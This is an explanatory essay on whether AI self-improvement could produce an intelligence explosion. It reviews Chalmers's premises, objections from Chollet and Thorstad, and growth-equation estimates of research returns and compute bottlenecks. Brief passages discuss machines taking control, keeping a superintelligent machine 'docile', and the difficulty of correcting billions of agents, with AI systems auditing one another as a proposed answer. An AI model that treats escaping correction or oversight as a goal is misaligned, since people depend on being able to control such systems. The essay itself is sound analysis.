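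Mathematicians wanted to understand why the hypothesis is true, as well as to know that it is. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the November results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. A first look suggested to Tao that the proof draws on arithmetic geometry and the full power of modern work in the Langlands program, a web of links between distant parts of mathematics, both of which human mathematicians built. Even much shorter AI-assisted papers can be hard to read. Quanta Magazine reports that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called a nearly 100-page paper on the six-dimensional sphere, which Alpöge wrote using Claude, "so poorly written".

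These results fit the fourth reading unusually well because two of the problems were on a list that independent experts had drawn up in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute published the list of seven problems in 2000, with a million-dollar prize for each. People had solved one by the start of 2026, and AI systems working with a few mathematicians had solved two more before the end of November.

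One objection is that people might eventually have solved these problems without AI. That is possible, but nobody solved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, and it is hard to name a reasonable time limit within which people could have done so last autumn without AI. A better objection is that people chose the problems, set up the agents and supplied centuries of mathematics. People and AI solved each problem together, which counts against the claim that the machines did it alone but does not show that AI only repeats what people already know.

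The results also cover a small part of what there is to know. *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) reported new results from GPT-6 Astra in areas from group theory to quantum complexity, and unreleased models have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess. Even if it were solved, humanity's implicit knowledge would not grow. An engineer may also learn very little from a theorem about a fluid. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather.

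The results are similar in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, and it got the right final answer to 49 of them for under $3 each on average. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, so people can work out these answers too. The model's advantages are speed, low cost and, in some cases, accuracy. Graders first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. But all 50 were well-defined calculations, and none required the model to measure anything.

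### Why checkable fields moved first

In mathematics, calculation and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. This lets developers reward correct answers automatically during training. Villalobos and colleagues note that models have learned well from machine-made data in mathematics, programming and games for this reason, and that it is less clear how far the method extends to fields where answers are harder to verify. After training, a model working on a real problem can also make thousands of attempts and discard the ones that fail.

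If checking an idea takes one second, a single computer can check 86,400 ideas in a day. If each check takes a week in a laboratory, testing the same number one after another would take more than 1,600 years. More laboratories would shorten that, but somebody has to build them, and ten thousand agents sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments by picking more promising ones, and simulations can sometimes replace them, but experiments that require growing cells still have to wait for the cells to grow.

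Knowledge of particular places also lags because, unlike a mathematical proof, it soon goes out of date. A system would have to keep collecting facts such as what is on a shelf or where someone keeps a spare key.

### Programs as knowledge in use

A working program is good evidence that its author knew something and could apply it. In 2026, engineers used AI agents to write some very large programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

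That is almost 49,000 lines of the old program a day. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 17 days to read one day's worth, so the engineer can't have supervised the work by carefully reading every line.

In a more expensive project, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, used AI to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

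Both projects replaced existing software, which made them easier to check than new inventions. An engineer can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. When there is no old version, somebody has to decide what the program should do and how to test it, and current agents are less reliable when the goal is vague.

So an AI system can already write almost any large program it needs, if the specification is clear. But the program must run on a computer to have any effect, and in these two cases the engineers supplied the code, the computers and the permission to change the software.

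## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

An AI system that can write almost any well-specified program can also write programs that train AI systems. If it does this better than the people who built it, its successor should be even better at it and could build another. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and if it compressed years of AI progress into months or less, it would be an intelligence explosion. The argument for expecting one is more than sixty years old, so we can compare some of its premises with what has happened since.

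### From Turing to Vinge

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), the mathematician Alan Turing questioned the common belief that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He suggested that thinking machines would probably soon surpass people, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage. He described machines that improve through experience and conversation, but he didn't say that they would design better machines.

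The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, added that step. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

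Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his guess about the method was more accurate. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of a language model.

The first step of Good's reasoning is sound. If people built the machine and it designs better than people do, then with the same resources it can design a better machine than itself. But the process continues only if the second machine is also a better designer than the first, by enough to make a third machine worth having, and Good's definition doesn't guarantee that.

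The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the argument famous under the name "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the change to the arrival of human beings. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that tested ideas much faster still might leave us as far behind as we left the animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and about four years of that range remain. He also wrote that if nobody could automate the design work required by ever more complex hardware, hardware progress would level off, and people would have very powerful computers but no intelligence explosion.

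### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into premises so that critics would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, counts a system as human-level AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI above human level is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

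1. There will be human-level AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI above human level (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI above human level, there will soon be superintelligence (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is far more cautious than a scenario in which a machine takes over before anyone can react.

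Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, object that a system could behave just like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because superhuman behaviour would transform the world with or without a mind behind it.

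In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Today's best systems arguably already meet his definition for most work that people do in text, although they are less reliable when the goal is vague.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. To reject the premise, a critic would have to explain why such improvements should stop working at the human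 level. In mathematics they kept working beyond it, as larger models and more reinforcement learning took AI systems from schoolwork to problems that no mathematician had been able to solve.

For the amplification premise Chalmers used a chain of systems, each of which creates a significantly more intelligent one. The chain continues only if what he calls the proportionality thesis is true. It says that when systems become more intelligent, their skill at designing other intelligent systems always grows at least in proportion. If so, a system that is 10% more intelligent than its creator can design a successor that is another 10% more intelligent. Chalmers suggested 100 times human intelligence as an example of what might count as superintelligence. Starting from the human level, three invented patterns of improvement give very different results:

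| Gain in each generation | Highest level the chain can reach | Generations needed to reach 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and so on | no limit | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation's number) | no limit | about 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (each gain half the last) | 1.21 times the start | never |

Every chain begins with the same 10% gain, so we could not tell from one generation which chain we were in. The middle row also shows that an explosion can fail to happen even if nothing limits how intelligent a system can become.

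The table leaves out time. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month and 49 years at one a year. To justify "soon", Chalmers added that AI systems above human level would probably run on hardware much faster than brains. He also described a separate "speed explosion", in which AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits would stop it, but probably well above the speed of human thought.

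### Thinking as an investment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the problem in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more thinking ability a system gains by using what it has to improve itself.

He illustrates this with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a pile, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for people to shut it down. It grew slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled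 every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky's uranium example shows why delay matters as well as the size of the return, though he doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI system that can improve only when somebody builds a new chip factory is slowed by the delay, as the pile is by its late neutrons, while one that can improve by rewriting its own software doesn't have to wait.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because results grow only with the logarithm of effort. Going from a thousand units of work to a million would then only double the result. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky roughly attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he has long debated the subject. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1.

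Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses the term recursive self-improvement for all of these outcomes, even when people still do nearly all the work. Evidence that AI helps build better AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an explosion.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

Chalmers's premises compare systems by intelligence, which assumes that one system can have more of it than another. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the writer Ted Chiang illustrates this assumption by restating recursive self-improvement in terms of people's I.Q. Someone with a high enough I.Q. would have to work out how to give a person an even higher one. No one has done that, but the comparison is a little unfair to AI because a program is much easier to edit than a brain.

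François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that most of those problems come from worlds without patterns, unlike ours.

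His example is a rule for predicting flips of a coin that may not be fair. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. This rule is more general than one that always gives 73%, because it can learn the bias of any coin. But it misses simple patterns. After eight repetitions of heads-tails, it gives heads a probability of 50%, whereas a person would feel fairly sure that heads comes next. People are therefore more general than the rule, and other systems could be more general still.

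That answers Chollet's theorem, but different abilities might still improve at different rates. Chalmers therefore offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one self-amplifying ability, such as programming, where systems with more of it can build systems with still more. That ability must also correlate with others we care about. If programming exploded and scientific reasoning improved with it, scientific reasoning would explode too.

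The evidence is mixed on how closely different abilities improve together. AI systems have improved at mathematics and programming together, but Li found that newer models recall obscure facts no better than older models of the same size. An explosion in programming skill might leave a system no better informed about minor museums until somebody gave it more parameters or a search tool. So even if AI abilities did explode, the claim that AI will know more than all of humanity would need further support.

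### Minds and their surroundings

Chollet also objects to the idea that a mind could improve on its own. In a November 2017 essay, whose main points Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that your brain is one part of a larger system that includes your body, your surroundings, other people and their culture. He says that your surroundings currently limit your intelligence more than your brain does, and that most human intelligence lies outside brains, in civilisation. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he notes that children who grow up in the wild can't later acquire language. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to keep increasing at a linear pace.

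Yudkowsky replies that nobody prominent in the debate thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its surroundings. He suggests that children may need human company to develop only because it was always present as humans evolved. As a counterexample to the need for civilisation, he cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days, it surpassed human players, who had centuries of accumulated knowledge to draw on.

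Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but a system can't learn how a cell behaves by playing against itself. AI research falls somewhere in between. A computer can score a new training method automatically, but the biggest training runs take three months or more. AI systems also learn from civilisation's written record, unlike a child in the wild, and their developers give them computers to work on. So Chollet's argument is good against a brain in a jar but weaker against the systems companies are building.

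*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, 2026) shares Chollet's starting point but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Chollet thinks civilisation holds back individual improvement, while the paper treats it as the source of intelligence explosions. It argues that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier explosions came from new ways of combining minds and had little to do with individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all. Later, writing and bureaucracy made institutions more capable than their members. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts had no idea what they did for the economy.

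They expect the next intelligence explosion to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents, with intelligence growing "like a city". Part of their evidence comes from single models. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contains something like a debate, in which different viewpoints question and correct one another. Amplifying this debate made the models more accurate on hard problems. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the debates became more common, even though no one had asked for them.

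None of Chalmers's premises requires a single self-improving mind. Evans and colleagues conclude that the idea of such a mind is "almost certainly wrong". They may be right, and the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem look more like a society than a single mind. But a society of agents that builds better agents has the same feedback loop. Yudkowsky writes that it matters little whether the improving system is one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves coherently from outside. A society of agents does pose a different control problem. Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone could correct billions of agents one at a time, so they want institutions in which some AI systems audit others and people hold some of the roles.

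### Harder ideas and physical limits

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI could approach human intelligence, but he argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires growth to last much longer than anyone has given us reason to expect. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer.

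In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, is a closer comparison to AI. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, so the research effort needed for each doubling doubled roughly every ten years.

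Transistor counts still kept doubling because companies kept adding researchers and money. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would become the extra researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if AI did all the work, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the workforce might grow faster than the difficulty. That depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which researchers have only begun to estimate.

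Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. If the part that can't be sped up takes a share *s* of the original time, the maximum speed-up is 1/*s*. Automating 99% of AI research would therefore make it at most a hundred times faster, and any remaining wait for experiments or chips would still count. There are also physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers replies that human thought is probably nowhere near the limits of what physics allows. That is plausible, but it shows only that AI could surpass us, and bottlenecks could still make its progress slow.

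Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. Hardly anyone believes that computers are now 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972, as they would be if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of scale. On chess's Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead to a hundred to one. So when a system's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another. Neither side can therefore settle the matter by choosing a scale, and it makes more sense to ask what the systems can do.

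Thorstad's most convincing point is that Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with only one example. Chalmers wrote that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this shows high returns only at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

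Fast early growth is a poor guide to later growth. In 1960, a well-known model based on past growth projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is about eight billion. Thorstad's objections leave the amplification premise with little support from Chalmers, though they don't show that it is false.

### What could stop the process

Chalmers thought defeaters were the most serious obstacle to an explosion, particularly motivational defeaters. People might decide not to build systems that could lead to an explosion, or might prevent others from building them. AI systems above human level might also decline to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because the systems saw that it wasn't in their own interests.

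Vinge thought prevention was hopeless, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. Chalmers heard much the same from cadets and staff at West Point, who didn't expect the American government to stop AI if a foreign power might then win the race. But this kind of AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and an estimated 90% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and China, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. Such an agreement may be unlikely, and it would have to last a long time, but prevention no longer requires every government to cooperate.

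### Three loops that already exist

People have built things that help to improve themselves before, and none of them has exploded.

A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a machine. It can also translate its own code. Suppose a programmer writes an excellent compiler but has only a bad one to translate it with. The translated compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. If the programmer then uses it to translate its own code, the new copy runs fast as well. Translating the code a third time produces the same program, because the code hasn't changed. The compiler has made itself faster but no better at designing compilers, so it stops improving until a person has a new idea.

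Chip-design software has a longer-lasting loop. Better chips run better design tools, which engineers use to make better chips. Over fifty years, this helped to double the number of transistors on a chip 25 times, a 33-million-fold increase. But each doubling still took two years, and the work required ever more researchers. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ from earlier technologies because it could replace people in a growing share of the work. With design tools, people still had to invent the manufacturing processes and build the factories. If AI systems took over all the research, human labour would no longer limit progress. They would still have to wait for factories if an improvement required new chips, which is why Chan and colleagues focus on software.

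Human science is the most general of the three loops, and people on both sides claim it as evidence. Scientists use instruments, computers and mathematics that earlier scientists made. Chollet accepts in an interview clip (AI Podcast, *François Chollet*) that recursive self-improvement is real, but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky sees the human brain as a bottleneck that AI could remove. He writes that farming, science and computers all produced gains that built on earlier gains, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent.

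He also argues that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. That is some evidence that better brains don't become exponentially harder to find. But natural selection designed those brains, and it didn't get better at designing as they improved. We therefore can't learn from the history of evolution whether better minds are proportionately better at designing minds. We can't learn it from the history of science either, since scientists have never been able to redesign themselves.

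### The premise that carries the weight

The equivalence and extension premises are well supported. AI systems have reached human level at much mental work and surpassed it in parts of mathematics. Chalmers also noted that a self-improving process could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, if it were good enough at improving AI. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the amplification premise, and within it on the proportionality thesis. When Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his article in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on that thesis.

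*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a recent survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the agent that does the tasks from what they call the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and decides which to keep. Developers can produce a series of better agents with an improver that never changes, much as a compiler can produce a faster copy of itself without any change to its optimization methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that better agents alone don't show that the ability to produce further improvements has grown.

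The proportionality thesis doesn't have to hold forever, though. If each generation were 10% more capable than the last, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold gain. Even shrinking gains can add up to a large increase if the early ones are big enough. If the first generation had double the ability of its creators and each later percentage gain were half the one before, ability would level off at about 4.8 times the starting level. Chalmers pointed out that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

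## Whether the self-improvement loop would speed up or fade

An intelligence explosion requires research ability to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists use a simple equation to compare these two rates in industries such as chip-making, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in the supplement to their paper.

### The growth equation

The equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

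*A* is the quality of AI software, which can be measured by the compute developers need to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method halves that compute, *A* doubles. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is how fast *A* is rising. *E* is research labour, or the number of researchers at work. An automated researcher that does the work of two people counts as two.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. Doubling *E* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so the speed doubles if λ is 1 and less than doubles if λ is lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* halves that rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

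Chan and colleagues assume that *E* grows in proportion to *A* when AI systems do all the research. If a software improvement halves the compute an automated researcher uses, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If it makes training more efficient instead, a developer can train a more capable system on the same chips, and Chan and colleagues assume that the system's usefulness rises in proportion. They call this second assumption potentially questionable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

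Replacing *E* with *kA*, where *k* is a constant, makes the growth rate *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. An *r* of 1.4 means each doubling of research effort produces 1.4 doublings of software quality.

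Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates for three fields of AI. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency about that often. The second case below uses invented values in which ideas get harder to find a little faster than the workforce can compensate.

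| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 1.39 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 115% |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | about 17 months | about 75 months |
| Growth rate at the end compared with the start | 11 times | 0.3 times |

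Nine doublings would cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 512. At a constant pace, they would take about 40 months. The second loop fades, but it still produces the same improvement in just over six years. Finding that *r* is below 1 would count against an explosion, but it wouldn't show that AI progress was about to stop.

In the first case, all later doublings combined would take less than two months. Software quality would become infinite about 19 months after the start, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because of physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

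How fast progress would accelerate depends on the difference between λ and β, not on *r* alone. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but nine doublings would take about 25 months instead of 17.

### The jump in the workforce

Both cases start from today's pace, which thousands of human researchers achieve with some help from AI. Full automation could also suddenly increase the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers.

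Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for this figure being about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for customers.

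Going from thousands of researchers to millions is a thousandfold increase. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that progress would immediately become about 16,000 times faster and that the first doubling would take 12 minutes, which is too short for a training run to start properly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. The jump in the workforce would probably speed up progress, but we can't use the equation to work out by how much.

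### The estimates of *r*

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated *r* by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software quality. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each field. The table also includes two estimates reported in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). One is an older estimate for chess programs, and the other is Tadepalli's own, which mainly concerns the cost of running models.

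| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (Ho and Whitfill) | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Efficiency of running models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues, 2024) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

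A slightly earlier and influential report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, and concluded that full automation could produce dramatically better systems within months without any more chips. Tadepalli gives the report's range for *r* as 1 to 4.

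The data behind all these estimates are poor. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, uses a type of connection inspired by work in computer vision. If academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, counting it would raise *r*, because the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, including better scaffolding, which makes their values of *r* too low.

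Other errors make it look too high. The stock of chips grew quickly over the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on having more hardware. The transformer, for example, helps far more at large scale than at small scale. Ho and Whitfill add that an estimated λ above 1 is unrealistic, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. They hope the errors in λ and β cancel out in the ratio, but that wouldn't correct the 17-month figure, which depends on the difference between λ and β.

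Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models' efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in efficiency by the logarithm of the growth in research input gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

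### Compute for experiments

The growth equation leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Adding researchers helps far less if they all have to share the same number of chips. Eth and Davidson treated this limit as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using about 20% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1, as with weedkiller and people who pull up weeds. They are complements when σ is below 1, as with ovens and bakers, since a bakery with one oven gains almost nothing from a hundredth baker.

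Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They first treated compute itself as the input. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that σ came out at 2.58. If that is right, more thinking can largely replace more chips, and an explosion requires only that *r* exceed 1.

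Whitfill and Wu then considered that testing an idea might require an experiment nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown so quickly that each large experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though compute has become cheaper. When they used the number of such experiments as the input, they estimated σ at −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion on their own.

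More efficient software doesn't increase the number of these experiments, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and for the biggest training runs by the same factor. Researchers could run more experiments if they learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small runs is already possible in some cases. But such tests may reveal little about which ideas work at full size.

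I wouldn't put much weight on either value of σ. The data include almost no direct figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Being wrong by the same factor every year would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could badly distort the second estimate.

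Between those extremes is the case where σ is exactly 1. More researchers always help, but less than they would if compute grew too. With compute accounting for two-thirds of research input, doubling only the researchers raises the total by about 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides *r* by three. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the other two fall even lower. Applying the same correction to the first worked case, by dividing λ by three, would stretch its nine doublings from 17 months to more than 23 years. (No company would keep the same chips for that long.)

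Even if compute and labour are strong complements, software progress might speed up a lot before compute became the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a version in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. If compute and labour have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives 32 for that σ, 512 for a σ of 0.9 and only 2 for a σ of 0.5. These three values of σ are closer together than the two that Whitfill and Wu estimated from the same 27 observations. Whether the result is an explosion or a modest speed-up therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured well.

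Compute can also limit progress in a way that σ doesn't measure, because some algorithms show their full value only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing without more compute. They cite evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large runs, though less strongly than in this example.

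Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment to answer the question: randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how much they improve the software. A company could do this with teams of AI agents for less money than with people. Only a company that can afford the largest training runs could run the largest experiments, though.

### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems that are better at the work than they are.

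AI research is fairly well suited to the automatic checks that have eased this problem in mathematics and programming, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new model learns faster. Some changes take months to test, but many small ones don't. A lack of data could still hold back fields such as biology even if AI research advanced quickly.

Automating every job with today's algorithms might require millions of examples of each one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* suggests automating AI research first and letting the resulting systems invent an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, as people do.

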